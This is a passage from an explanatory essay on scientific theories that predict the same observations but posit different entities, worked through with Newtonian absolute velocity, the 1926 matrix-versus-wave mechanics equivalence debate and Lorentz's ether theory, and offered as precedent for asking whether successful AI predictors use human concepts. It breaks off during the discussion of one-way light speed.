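# Scientific theories that predict the same but disagree about what exists, as precedent for AI world models

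## What it means for two theories to predict the same and disagree about what exists

Two scientific theories can make the same predictions and still differ over what the world contains. Philosophers of science have argued about such pairs for more than a century, mostly using examples from physics. They usually ask how far a theory's success justifies belief in the parts of it that nobody can observe. More recently, people who study AI have turned to the same examples. Many AI systems learn by prediction, and it is an open question whether a system that predicted very well would use concepts that humans share. The reasoning is that if physicists have had equal success with different pictures of the world, a machine might also predict well with a picture different from ours.

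### Ontology, evidence and underdetermination

A theory's *ontology* is the objects, properties and relations that exist if the theory is true. In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun and planets circle the earth, while in Copernicus's the earth is one of several planets circling the sun. The book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* recounts that for a time astronomers thought either theory could account for all their observations of the planets.

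Philosophers say that the evidence in such a case *underdetermines* the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the idea with groceries. Someone who knows only that a friend spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each can rule out six oranges, but can't tell whether the friend bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination.

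Often more evidence would help. In *temporary underdetermination*, two theories fit all the evidence so far but would disagree about some observation that nobody has yet made. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. In the nineteenth century the physicist Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds, and light turned out to be faster in air. (Pierre Duhem, the French physicist whose 1906 book is the classic source on underdetermination, thought even this less than decisive. The result showed an error somewhere in the particle theorists' assumptions, and he was sure that with enough effort they could have built a particle theory to fit it.)

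Two theories are *empirically equivalent* if they agree on every possible observation, not only on those made so far. This leads to *permanent underdetermination*, in which no possible observation could decide between the theories. De Haro (2020) reports in *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine counted future observations too, as well as observations at places and times that nobody can reach. De Haro also discusses a looser definition, due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which requires only that the observable parts of the two theories' models have the same structure. On De Haro's reading, the looser definition can make a hot lattice of magnetic spins equivalent to a cold one, because a mathematical map carries every quantity of the first into a quantity of the second. Quine's definition is the natural one for comparing predictors that forecast the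 same data, because it requires them to give the same forecast for the same question.

Finite data always leave some temporary underdetermination. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new measurement rules out infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain. But any two of these remaining curves differ somewhere, and a measurement there would distinguish them. Two AI systems with equal scores on a finite test are in the same position unless someone can show that they agree everywhere else.

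It is hard to establish that two theories will always make the same predictions. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out in 1991 that a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how instruments work. Those assumptions change, and so does what instruments can detect, so theories that look equivalent today may make different predictions later. The common reply is to compare whole systems of belief, including the auxiliary assumptions. This preserves the idea of permanent equivalence but makes it harder to apply to any particular pair of theories that a physicist would recognise.

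Two formulations may also agree on every observation because they are *notational variants*, which describe the world in the same way but use different words or symbols. For example, forecasts of 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit give the same temperature. Philosophers disagree about how to tell variants from real rivals when the mathematics is less familiar than a temperature scale.

### Newton's theory with an undetectable velocity

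Van Fraassen gave the simplest exact example of empirical equivalence in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed backdrop to all motion. If absolute space exists, every body has an absolute velocity as well as velocities relative to other bodies. Van Fraassen writes TN(*v*) for Newton's laws of motion and gravitation (TN) plus the postulate that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through absolute space at constant velocity *v*. Newton believed the version with *v* equal to zero.

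To see that every value of *v* gives the same observations, let body *i* have mass $m_i$ and position $x_i(t)$ in absolute space. Newton's laws require

$$m_i \ddot{x}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} G\, m_i m_j \frac{x_j - x_i}{|x_j - x_i|^3}$$

where the two dots stand for acceleration and $G$ is the gravitational constant. Now add the same constant velocity $w$ to the motion of every body. This is a Galilean transformation:

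$$x_i'(t) = x_i(t) + wt$$

Each velocity increases by $w$. Each acceleration stays as it was, because $w$ does not change with time, so the left side of the law is unaffected. The right side contains only differences between positions, and the added term cancels out of those:

$$x_j' - x_i' = (x_j + wt) - (x_i + wt) = x_j - x_i$$

The new history therefore also obeys Newton's laws. The centre of gravity now moves at $v + w$, because its position is a weighted average of the bodies' positions. This turns a possible history under TN(*v*) into one under TN(*v* + *w*), with the same distances and relative velocities at every moment. Since $w$ can be any velocity, a history under any version of the theory can be turned into a history under any other in this way. If the whole system drifts at 100 kilometres a second, for example, eclipses fall on the same dates and a year lasts as long as before.

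The transformation has to include the stars, because if only the solar system sped up, astronomers would see it move relative to them. That is presumably why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the velocity of the entire universe in its example.

The derivation also needs two assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that forces depend only on relative quantities, as gravity does in Newton's law. Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026), in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe*, describe a force that works like gravity, except that its strength varies with the absolute speed of the two bodies' centre of mass. Such a force obeys Newton's third law and follows the same rule in all places and directions, yet an experimenter could learn something about the absolute speed of two balls by measuring the pull between them.

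The other assumption is that observers read their results from relative quantities, such as the position of a needle against a dial. Manero and colleagues object that Newton's theory gives no reason for it. In their example, a measuring device and a target of equal mass collide head-on and elastically. They exchange velocities, so the device leaves with the absolute velocity that the target had before the collision. The device's final motion records the target's earlier motion, although nobody could copy that record onto a dial. The philosopher John Roberts had argued in 2008 that results must be communicable. If Sally detected her absolute velocity and wrote it in a letter to Harry, adding a constant velocity to everything would change her velocity but not what she wrote, so the letter would be wrong. Manero and colleagues answer that facts about human communication cannot settle what would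 be detectable in a Newtonian universe.

They have a point against anyone who claims to prove from Newton's laws alone that absolute velocity is undetectable, though they do not claim that it is detectable. Their point matters less for comparing predictors, because a forecaster, human or artificial, learns from records such as digits, text and images. These records are arrangements of ink, charge or light relative to a page, a circuit or a sensor, and a Galilean transformation does not change those arrangements. All the versions of TN(*v*) therefore give the same forecasts for such data.

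It is less clear how deeply they disagree, since all the versions contain absolute space, bodies, masses and forces, and differ only over the value of one quantity. They all differ more from the modern formulation of Newton's mechanics, which has no absolute space and in which all velocities are relative. *Rethinking Newton's Principia* (2016) points out that Newton's absolute space singles out a state of rest that his laws of motion do not. So TN(0) and the modern formulation make the same predictions but have different ontologies, because absolute velocity exists only in TN(0).

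### What to believe about the unobservable part

*Scientific realism* is the view that science aims at a literally true account of the world, including the parts that nobody can observe, and that to accept a theory is to believe it true. Van Fraassen's alternative, *constructive empiricism*, holds that science aims only for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true, and that a scientist who accepts a theory need believe no more than that. Van Fraassen counts as observable only what the unaided human senses can observe. De Haro drops this restriction, and the study of AI predictors doesn't need it either. In *The Scientific Image*, a fictitious philosopher called Leibniz\* accepts Newton's theory as empirically adequate but does not believe it true. Van Fraassen uses such examples to establish that believing a theory empirically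 adequate is different from believing it true, and that a scientist can do the first without the second. Many readers have taken him to be arguing that equivalent rivals make realism irrational, but Van Dyck's *Constructive Empiricism and the Argument from Underdetermination* shows fairly convincingly that he was not.

Realists have a good answer to the Newtonian case. The philosopher Kyle Stanford observes that the rivals are made by adding to Newton's theory a claim that, according to the theory itself, no evidence could support. A sensible Newtonian can drop the claim about absolute velocity and keep everything else. Philosophers can also invent a rival to any theory, for example by supposing that powerful beings are faking our observations, but Stanford regards this as ordinary scepticism with no special bearing on science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers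 of science doubt that theories in general have serious empirical equivalents, because the convincing cases all come from one highly mathematical area of science. Stanford is more worried about temporary underdetermination. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they held, and he sees no reason to suppose that today's scientists do better.

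### The argument from precedent

A *predictor* is any system, human or artificial, that people judge by how well it forecasts observations. Its *world model* is the states and rules its predictions come from. Sometimes one can find these inside the system, and sometimes one infers them from its behaviour. For example, a navigation program's answers might all fit a single street map, whether or not its memory contains anything laid out like a map.

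Newton's example can be restated with three programs that forecast eclipses. The first stores the positions of the sun, earth and moon with the solar system's centre of gravity fixed. The second stores them with a drift of 100 kilometres a second, which cancels when the program calculates the directions in which the bodies appear. The third stores only distances and relative velocities. All three print the same dates, so someone who saw only the dates could not tell the programs apart, but a programmer who inspected what they store could. Nobody can inspect the universe in this way to check for an absolute velocity.

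The argument from precedent can now be set out in steps:

1. Physicists have had theories that were equally successful at prediction and had different ontologies.
2. So success at prediction does not by itself single out an ontology.
3. Training selects an AI predictor for success at prediction.
4. An AI predictor's concepts depend on its success no more tightly than a theory's ontology depends on the theory's success.
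5. So an AI predictor's success does not guarantee that it uses human concepts.

People are likely to pass over step 4, where I think most of the difficulty lies. Step 1 also needs care. If the theories were tied only temporarily, further data would have separated them, and a predictor with far more data than any human might be pushed towards one of them. The conclusion is also modest, since "does not guarantee" is a much weaker claim than "probably will not". Laudan complained in 1990 that champions of underdetermination defended weak versions of the thesis but drew their conclusions from much stronger ones, and it would be easy to make the same mistake here.

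The argument also runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Given the two assumptions above, success at prediction does not determine whether absolute velocity exists. The general question of whether predictive success determines what exists is about the world and the evidence for claims about it, and it would arise even if there were no AI systems.

Whether successful prediction settles what exists is a separate question from whether it settles which concepts a learner uses. A physicist who believes TN(0) and a physicist who believes that everything drifts at 100 kilometres a second disagree about what exists, but they have the same concepts and would do the same calculations. Conversely, an astronomer may forecast tides from the positions of the moon and sun while a harbour master forecasts them from the rhythm of past tides. They use different concepts without disagreeing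 about what exists. Which concepts a learner ends up with also depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A learner with a strong bias towards economy would leave out a drift that always cancels.

The concepts of one theory can sometimes be translated into those of another. Translating between the versions of TN(*v*) is trivial, since it only requires adding or subtracting $wt$. Translation can also work in only one direction. *Empirical Equivalence, Artificial Gauge Freedom and a Generalized Kretschmann Objection* (2009) describes an example from the philosopher Clark Glymour, in which a physics teacher encounters a theory with two quantities, "gorce" and "morce", whose sum acts exactly as Newton's force does. Anyone who knows the gorce and the morce can work out the force, but the force alone does not determine how much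 of it is gorce. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether humans could translate the concepts of a powerful AI system into their own. If they could, differences in concepts would be much less worrying, even if they were common.

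## Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, 1925 to 1932

A philosopher invented the theories TN(*v*), except for the version Newton held. Early quantum mechanics, by contrast, had two theories that working physicists defended against each other. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed *matrix mechanics* in Göttingen, and Paul Dirac worked along similar lines in Cambridge. In early 1926 Erwin Schrödinger, in Zurich, published *wave mechanics*. The two theories looked nothing alike but gave the same energies for the hydrogen atom, and that March Schrödinger argued that they were mathematically equivalent.

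Textbooks and histories have long repeated Schrödinger's conclusion that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics were equivalent. If he was right, physicists had two very different accounts of the atom that made the same predictions. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that the theories were not equivalent at the time and became so only after physicists had changed both of them.

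### Transition tables and vibrating charge

In Niels Bohr's model of 1913, an electron in an atom can occupy only certain orbits, each with a definite energy. The atom emits or absorbs light when the electron jumps between orbits. For a jump between states $n$ and $m$ the light has angular frequency

$$\omega_{nm} = \frac{E_n - E_m}{\hbar}$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. Physicists could measure the light, but nobody could observe an orbit. Heisenberg therefore discarded the electron's path and kept only quantities that belong to pairs of states, as Weinstein (2025) recounts in *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem*. In place of a position $x(t)$ he put a table of numbers $x_{nm}$, one for each transition. The squared size of a number is proportional to the brightness of the corresponding spectral line. To multiply two tables, he summed over the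 states in between:

$$(xy)_{nm} = \sum_k x_{nk}\, y_{km}$$

Born recognised this as the rule for multiplying matrices. Under this rule $xp$ and $px$ can differ, and Born and Jordan postulated that for position $x$ and momentum $p$ they always differ by the same amount:

$$xp - px = i\hbar\, \mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This *commutation relation* replaced the older rule for selecting the allowed orbits.

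Nothing in the tables corresponds to an electron at a particular place. Heisenberg recalled in 1972 that "there was no picture of the atom". The founders disagreed about what the theory described. Muller writes that Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli doubted that particles were real, while Born and Jordan thought the collision experiments in Göttingen had established that they were.

Schrödinger held that an electron is a vibrating cloud of charge and matter spread through ordinary space. A wave function $\psi$ describes the cloud, whose charge density at each point is $e|\psi|^2$, where $e$ is the electron's total charge. He settled on this formula in June 1926, after using a different one in March. Bohr's states became the cloud's natural modes of vibration, like the notes of a violin string. In a single mode the charge density does not change, which gave Schrödinger a possible explanation of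 why an atom in such a state emits no light. The cloud could also act as the source of an ordinary electromagnetic field in James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Matrix mechanics had no such cloud, and Jordan had replaced the field with matrices.

### One oscillator, solved twice

A *harmonic oscillator* is a body of mass $m$ that a spring-like force pulls back towards a central point. In classical physics it swings at a fixed angular frequency $\omega$, and its energy is

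$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \frac{1}{2} m\omega^2 x^2$$

Both theories can solve this system completely. The calculations below use modern notation.

In matrix mechanics the classical equation of motion, $\ddot{x} = -\omega^2 x$, still holds, but now for the whole table. Each entry oscillates at its own frequency $\omega_{nm}$, so differentiating it twice multiplies it by $-\omega_{nm}^2$. The equation of motion becomes

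$$(\omega_{nm}^2 - \omega^2)\, x_{nm} = 0$$

An entry can therefore be nonzero only if the two energies are exactly $\hbar\omega$ apart. If there is one state at each energy and we number the states in order of increasing energy, the position matrix can have nonzero entries only between immediate neighbours.

The commutation relation fixes the size of these entries. Momentum is mass times velocity, so $p_{nm} = i m \omega_{nm} x_{nm}$. Substituting this into the $n$th diagonal entry of $xp - px = i\hbar\,\mathbf{1}$ gives

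$$2m \sum_k \omega_{kn}\, |x_{nk}|^2 = \hbar$$

Only the two neighbours contribute. The upper one has $\omega_{kn} = \omega$ and the lower one has $\omega_{kn} = -\omega$, so

$$|x_{n,n+1}|^2 - |x_{n,n-1}|^2 = \frac{\hbar}{2m\omega}$$

The energy is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the series of states must have a lowest member. Call it $n = 0$. It has no lower neighbour, which makes $|x_{01}|^2$ equal to $\hbar/2m\omega$. Each step up adds the same amount again:

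$$|x_{n,n+1}|^2 = (n+1)\frac{\hbar}{2m\omega}$$

The energies are the diagonal entries of $H$. The kinetic and potential terms contribute equally, and together they give

$$E_n = m\omega^2\left(|x_{n,n+1}|^2 + |x_{n,n-1}|^2\right) = \left(n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\hbar\omega$$

In units of $\sqrt{\hbar/2m\omega}$, and with the phases chosen to make every entry positive, the position matrix begins

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & \cdots \\ 1 & 0 & \sqrt{2} & 0 & \cdots \\ 0 & \sqrt{2} & 0 & \sqrt{3} & \cdots \\ 0 & 0 & \sqrt{3} & 0 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

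Schrödinger started from a differential equation for the shape of the vibration:

$$-\frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\frac{d^2\psi}{dx^2} + \frac{1}{2}m\omega^2x^2\,\psi = E\psi$$

For most values of $E$ the solutions grow without limit far from the centre, and no cloud with a finite total charge can do that. The acceptable solutions occur only at $E_n = (n + \tfrac{1}{2})\hbar\omega$, the energies that the matrices gave. With $a = \sqrt{\hbar/m\omega}$, the two lowest modes are

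$$\psi_0 = \frac{1}{(\pi a^2)^{1/4}}\, e^{-x^2/2a^2}, \qquad \psi_1 = \frac{1}{(\pi a^2)^{1/4}}\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{a}\, e^{-x^2/2a^2}$$

The position matrix also comes out of these functions. Multiply the two modes together with $x$ between them, and integrate over all space:

$$\int \psi_0\, x\, \psi_1\, dx = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{a^2\sqrt{\pi}} \int x^2 e^{-x^2/a^2}\, dx = \frac{a}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hbar}{2m\omega}}$$

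This is the first non-zero entry of the matrix. The others follow from a general property of the modes:

$$x\,\psi_n = \sqrt{\frac{\hbar}{2m\omega}}\left(\sqrt{n+1}\;\psi_{n+1} + \sqrt{n}\;\psi_{n-1}\right)$$

The integral of the product of two different modes is zero, so the integral of $\psi_m x \psi_n$ is zero unless the modes are neighbours. For neighbours, it gives the same square roots as before.

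The agreement impressed Schrödinger because the older quantum theory gave whole multiples of $\hbar\omega$, without the extra half. He wrote in his second paper on wave mechanics that "our quantum levels are exactly those of Heisenberg's theory".

### Schrödinger's argument of March 1926

The integral over pairs of modes is the heart of Schrödinger's argument. He began by associating an operation on functions with each of the two basic quantities. For position, the operation is to multiply the function by $x$. For momentum, it is to differentiate the function and multiply by $-i\hbar$. These operations obey the commutation relation:

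$$x\left(-i\hbar\frac{d\psi}{dx}\right) + i\hbar\frac{d}{dx}(x\psi) = i\hbar\,\psi$$

Wave mechanics had not needed these operators before. Muller points out that Schrödinger introduced them only in order to compare the theories.

He then took a complete set of functions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that were mutually perpendicular, in the sense that the product of any two integrates to zero. From any operator $\hat{A}$ he built a matrix:

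$$A_{jk} = \int \phi_j^*\, \hat{A}\, \phi_k\, dx$$

The recipe turns sums of operators into sums of matrices and products into products, so the matrices for position and momentum obey the same commutation relation as the operators. If the functions are the atom's own modes of vibration, the energy matrix is also diagonal and the matrices satisfy Heisenberg's equations of motion. Solving Schrödinger's differential equation therefore gives the same result as diagonalising the energy matrix, and physicists found it far easier. Pauli, in a letter to Jordan in April 1926, and the American physicist Carl Eckart, in a paper that September, independently found the same integral.

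Before this, wave mechanics had no way to calculate the brightness of spectral lines. Matrix mechanics could calculate it from the entries of the position matrix. While proving the two theories equivalent, Schrödinger showed how to compute those entries from his wave functions, and he altered wave mechanics by adding the rule for brightness as a new postulate.

So far the argument ran from waves to matrices. For the converse he appealed to *moments*, which are the averages of the powers of $x$. Given the position matrix, one can multiply it by itself to obtain all its powers, and the diagonal entries of the powers should be moments of the squared wave functions:

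$$(x^n)_{jj} = \int x^n\, \psi_j(x)^2\, dx$$

Schrödinger asserted that, under very general conditions, a function's moments determine it. The oscillator's lowest state ($j = 0$) shows how this should work. The odd moments are zero, the second is $\hbar/2m\omega$, and the fourth is three times the square of the second. These are the moments of a bell curve, and that curve is $\psi_0^2$. He concluded that the theories were "completely equivalent from the mathematical point of view".

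Schrödinger still thought it mattered which theory a physicist believed. In the same paper he rejected the idea that physics should only give an economical description of the connections between observable quantities, and argued that wave mechanics was better physics because it gave an intelligible picture of the atom.

### Muller's case against the equivalence

Some of Muller's objections concern the proof. No finite matrices can satisfy the commutation relation, because their diagonal entries in $xp - px$ always add up to zero and those of $i\hbar\,\mathbf{1}$ do not. The matrices must therefore be infinite, and multiplying them involves infinite sums, which may not converge. The postulates of matrix mechanics did not guarantee that they would. Schrödinger also admitted in a footnote that he had not proved that every matrix has a corresponding operator.

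The step about moments is even weaker. The only theorem Muller could find that Schrödinger might have relied on applies to functions that are real and never negative. That is enough to recover $\psi_0$, but $\psi_1$ is negative on one side of the centre and positive on the other, and its square does not show where the sign changes. The restriction to non-negative functions excludes most of the solutions Schrödinger had already published, including $\psi_1$. Other wave functions are complex, and some fall off too slowly for their moments to be finite.

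Muller's more important claim is that the theories were not equivalent, so no proof could have filled these gaps. Wave mechanics had a *state space*, the set of all states a system can be in, which consisted of the wave functions. Matrix mechanics had tables of transitions but nothing to represent an atom in a particular state. This was deliberate, since Heisenberg regarded the abolition of unobservable states as a personal victory. Matrix mechanics also had no counterpart of ordinary space, so a wave theorist's statements about the charge density at a given distance from the nucleus, or about a detector finding the electron in a certain region, could not be translated into matrices.

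These differences in content affected what an experiment might find. Suppose that a charge detector covers a region $A$. If the electron really is a cloud, the charge inside the region is

$$e\int_A |\psi|^2\, dx$$

and this is usually less than $e$. For an oscillator in its lowest state, a detector covering everything to the right of the centre should register half the charge of an electron. Nothing in matrix mechanics suggested any value except the whole of $e$. So there was, at least in principle, an experiment that could decide between them.

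This prediction assumes that a detector responds to whatever part of the cloud lies inside it, and Schrödinger had no worked-out theory of detectors. A negative result therefore would not have refuted him outright. The theories were still not empirically equivalent, because nobody had reason to expect that every reasonable account of detectors would remove the difference. Existing evidence was also a problem for Schrödinger, as he recognised from the start, because measurements of charge had always given whole multiples of $e$.

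A second difference appeared that summer, when Born used wave mechanics to calculate what happens when particles collide with atoms. Physicists could not do this with matrix mechanics, which then applied only to periodic motion.

The two theories shared very little evidence. By Muller's count, in March 1926 both could account for only four measured spectral frequencies. These were from the Balmer series, the light hydrogen emits when it drops to its second energy level, here from the third, fourth, fifth and sixth. Both theories also explained why orbital angular momentum comes in whole units, and they agreed about a few idealised systems such as the oscillator. The older theory of Bohr and Arnold Sommerfeld still covered more data than either. In the previous section's terms, this was temporary underdetermination.

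### What von Neumann supplied

John von Neumann, a Hungarian mathematician, began to put the new physics on a rigorous footing in 1927 and completed the work in a book of 1932. He gave matrix mechanics the state space that it had lacked. Any wave function can be written as a sum of modes,

$$\psi = c_0\psi_0 + c_1\psi_1 + c_2\psi_2 + \cdots$$

and the list of coefficients $(c_0, c_1, c_2, \ldots)$ contains the same information as the function. The correspondence also preserves size:

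$$\sum_n |c_n|^2 = \int |\psi|^2\, dx$$

So a state can be either a function or a list. The functions form a *Hilbert space*, and so do the lists. A Hilbert space is roughly a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. A matrix is an operation that turns one list into another. Von Neumann specified which lists each operation may act on, and this removed the trouble with infinite sums. He also showed how to use the position matrix to get the probability of finding a particle in a given region, which the founders of matrix mechanics had been unable to express.

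Von Neumann's uniqueness theorem of 1931 repaired the converse half of Schrödinger's argument. It covers pairs of operators that satisfy the commutation relation for a system with finitely many moving parts, meet some technical conditions, and are *irreducible*, meaning they do not split into separate blocks that never mix. Two copies of the oscillator's matrices placed side by side would still obey the commutation relation but would be reducible. The calculation above excluded such cases by assuming one state at each energy. Von Neumann proved that a *unitary* transformation turns any of these irreducible pairs into any other. This is a change of coordinates that preserves all lengths and angles, and therefore all probabilities. Any two complete sets of perpendicular functions are also related by a unitary transformation. Muller uses these two facts to match the admissible pairs of matrices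 with the possible sets of wave functions, which Schrödinger had tried to do with moments.

Von Neumann's results, however, connect later versions of the theories than those of March 1926. Born and Pauli had removed the clouds of charge from wave mechanics, keeping $|\psi|^2$ but making it the probability of finding a particle at a point. For the oscillator's lowest state, the theory now predicts that a detector covering the right-hand side will register a whole charge in half of the trials and nothing in the rest, instead of half a charge every time. The average is the same, but the individual results differ, and Schrödinger's continuous, deterministic account of the electron is gone. Wave mechanics had also gained an equation for change over time, which Schrödinger discovered three months after his equivalence paper.

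Matrix mechanics, which had originally excluded states, came to include them, along with probabilities for position. Heisenberg had at first rejected these probabilities, asking Pauli in February 1927 how there could be a probability for positions when the theory did not define positions. In Muller's reconstruction, the final versions of both theories also leave out the electromagnetic fields, which the earlier versions had treated differently. Both describe point-like particles with definite masses and charges.

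Even then the translation is not quite complete. The matrix version has no counterpart to the value of a wave function at one exact point, because functions that differ only at isolated points correspond to the same list of numbers. No prediction depends on such a value, so the two theories are still empirically equivalent.

Physicists at the time did not describe these changes as changes of theory. Heisenberg distinguished the formalism of wave mechanics from its interpretation, so he could use Schrödinger's convenient equation and dismiss the cloud of charge as an optional interpretation. Muller objects that the charge density was part of the mathematics of the original theory, and that replacing it with probabilities changed both the mathematics and the predictions. He allows that a broader definition of "formalism" might rescue Heisenberg's description. But the detector example is hard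 to dismiss as a difference in interpretation alone, because the two readings of $|\psi|^2$ predict different results in a single trial.

### Did Schrödinger mean something narrower?

Muller's account seems to make the physicists of 1926 look careless. *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct* defends them against it by arguing that Schrödinger's main aim was to show a "domain-specific ontological equivalence", limited to the stationary states of Bohr's atom, rather than a full mathematical equivalence. Solving the wave equation had unexpectedly given him Bohr's energy levels, and on this reading he wanted to know whether matrix mechanics agreed with wave mechanics about those states. Building matrices out of wave functions was enough to answer that.

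The structure of Schrödinger's paper gives this some support. He called the converse argument a "supplement", promised only a short preliminary sketch of it, and left the missing proof about operators to a footnote. He described the theories as intimately connected as well as identical. According to the same reply, neither he nor anyone else believed that the theories were completely equivalent empirically. Scattering experiments with light and electrons were already testing whether energy is exchanged continuously or in single events, and Schrödinger did not accept the evidence for single events until 1927.

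This is partly convincing as history, because it explains why an obviously unfinished converse alarmed so few readers. But Schrödinger did write that the equivalence "also exists conversely", and he told the physicist Wilhelm Wien in the same month that the two representations were totally equivalent mathematically. The reply concedes that the similar claim in the paper "certainly overstates the case". It seems more likely that he believed the stronger result but had proved only the weaker one.

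The word "ontological" is also misleading here. In March 1926 the theories predicted the same energies for an atom and the same light it could emit, but they differed about what was in the atom while it had one of those energies. Schrödinger said it contained vibrating charge, while Heisenberg declined to say what it contained. On the narrower reading, the theories shared a limited range of predictions, and physicists could calculate one theory's numbers from the other's functions.

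Both sides of the dispute over Schrödinger's intentions accept that the theories of 1926 were not known to agree on every possible observation, so it makes little difference to the argument from precedent which side is right. While the cloud of charge was a serious rival to Heisenberg's tables, the two theories differed over detectors and collisions. By the time there were versions that agreed on all predictions, physicists had abandoned the cloud. Weinstein describes matrices and waves as two realisations of one algebraic order rather than as rival ontologies, which is fair for the theories of 1932 but not for those of 1926. Physicists still dispute what the wave function represents, but the dispute is the same in either version of the mathematics. The case shows that people with very different concepts can calculate the same numbers from a small body of evidence, but it does not supply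 the stronger precedent of two theories that agree on every possible observation and still disagree about what exists.

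## Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity

The dispute between the Dutch physicist Hendrik Antoon Lorentz and Albert Einstein comes much closer than early quantum mechanics to a case of two theories that predict the same but disagree about what exists. The final form of Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions as special relativity for every experiment, but only Lorentz's theory includes an ether at rest and a single true time for the whole universe.

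Most nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium, the ether, which filled all of space. Lorentz's ether never moves, and electric and magnetic fields are states of it. Space and time are as Newton described them. The ether supplies a *preferred frame*, a state of motion that a theory treats as true rest. A rod moving through the ether at speed $v$ shrinks along its direction of motion from length $L$ to $L/\gamma$, where

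$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

and $c$ is the speed of light. A moving clock runs slow by the same factor. Both effects come from changes in the forces and motions inside matter, and together they hide the motion completely.

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity has no ether and no preferred frame. Two observers in uniform relative motion can each treat themselves as at rest. Each finds the other's rods short and the other's clocks slow, and neither is mistaken. In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski recast the theory as a four-dimensional geometry. In his version the world is a single *Minkowski spacetime*, which observers in different states of motion divide into space and time in different ways. Two distant events may be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, and there is no further fact about which observer is right.

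### The Michelson-Morley experiment

If the earth moves through the ether, light should take longer to travel some paths than others. In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), Michelson and Morley described an instrument that split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms to mirrors and back, and recombined them to make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. A change of one wavelength in the difference between the two paths moves the pattern by one fringe. The instrument floated on mercury so that they could turn it smoothly.

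Take each arm to be $L = 11$ metres, the length of the path after several reflections had folded it, and the earth's speed to be $v = 30$ km/s, its speed around the sun. Then $v/c$ is $10^{-4}$. Along the direction of motion, light chases a retreating mirror on the way out and meets an approaching one on the way back:

$$t_\parallel = \frac{L}{c-v} + \frac{L}{c+v} = \frac{2L}{c}\,\gamma^2$$

Across the direction of motion, the mirror moves sideways while the light is in flight, so the light follows a slanted path. Pythagoras's theorem gives $(ct_\perp/2)^2 = L^2 + (vt_\perp/2)^2$, and therefore

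$$t_\perp = \frac{2L}{c}\,\gamma$$

The difference between the two, expressed as a distance, is approximately

$$c\,(t_\parallel - t_\perp) \approx L\,\frac{v^2}{c^2} = 11 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{m}$$

which is 110 nanometres. Turning the instrument by 90 degrees exchanges the arms and reverses the sign, so the total change is 220 nanometres. With yellow light of wavelength 550 nanometres, the fringes should move by 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley found that the movement was certainly less than a twentieth of this and probably less than a fortieth. Since the effect depends on the square of the speed, a fortieth of the expected shift corresponds to about a sixth of the earth's orbital speed.

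Lorentz and the Irish physicist George FitzGerald independently proposed that the arm lying along the motion contracts. Replacing $L$ by $L/\gamma$ in the expression for $t_\parallel$ gives

$$t_\parallel = \frac{2(L/\gamma)}{c}\,\gamma^2 = \frac{2L}{c}\,\gamma = t_\perp$$

so the fringes stay where they are. The contraction is tiny, about 55 nanometres in 11 metres. Nobody could check it with a ruler, because a ruler laid along the arm would shrink too.

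In special relativity the explanation is short. The instrument is at rest relative to the laboratory, both arms have length $L = 11$ metres, and light travels at $c$ in every direction, so each round trip lasts $2L/c$. A relativist can also calculate in the sun's frame, where the instrument is moving and one arm is shorter, and that calculation is identical to Lorentz's. The relativist differs from Lorentz only in denying that either frame gives the true lengths.

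The philosopher Karl Popper cited the contraction hypothesis as an unsatisfactory rescue that had no testable consequences of its own. As *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, part of a dissertation by the historian Michel Janssen, recounts, Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that this was wrong. Suppose the arms have different lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$. With contraction alone, the round trips differ by

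$$\Delta t = \frac{2\gamma(L_1 - L_2)}{c}$$

This changes with the earth's speed through the ether, which should vary over a day and over a year. The fringes should therefore drift, unless the vibrations in the light source also slow down by the factor $\gamma$. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike did the experiment in 1932 and saw no drift. The hypothesis that lengths contract but clocks don't slow is therefore testable and false. Popper conceded this but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity.

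### Why the one-way speed of light cannot decide

The Michelson-Morley experiment compares round trips. Timing light in one direction only would seem to be a more direct test. On Lorentz's account, light moves relative to the earth at $c - v$ in one direction and $c + v$ in the other, while on Einstein's it moves at $c$ in both.

Suppose that stations A and B are 3,000 kilometres apart, with B ahead of A in the direction of the earth's motion through the ether. Light should take about 10.001 milliseconds from A to B and 9.999 milliseconds from B to A. Good clocks can easily measure a difference of a microsecond. But timing a one-way trip requires two clocks, and someone has to synchronise them first.

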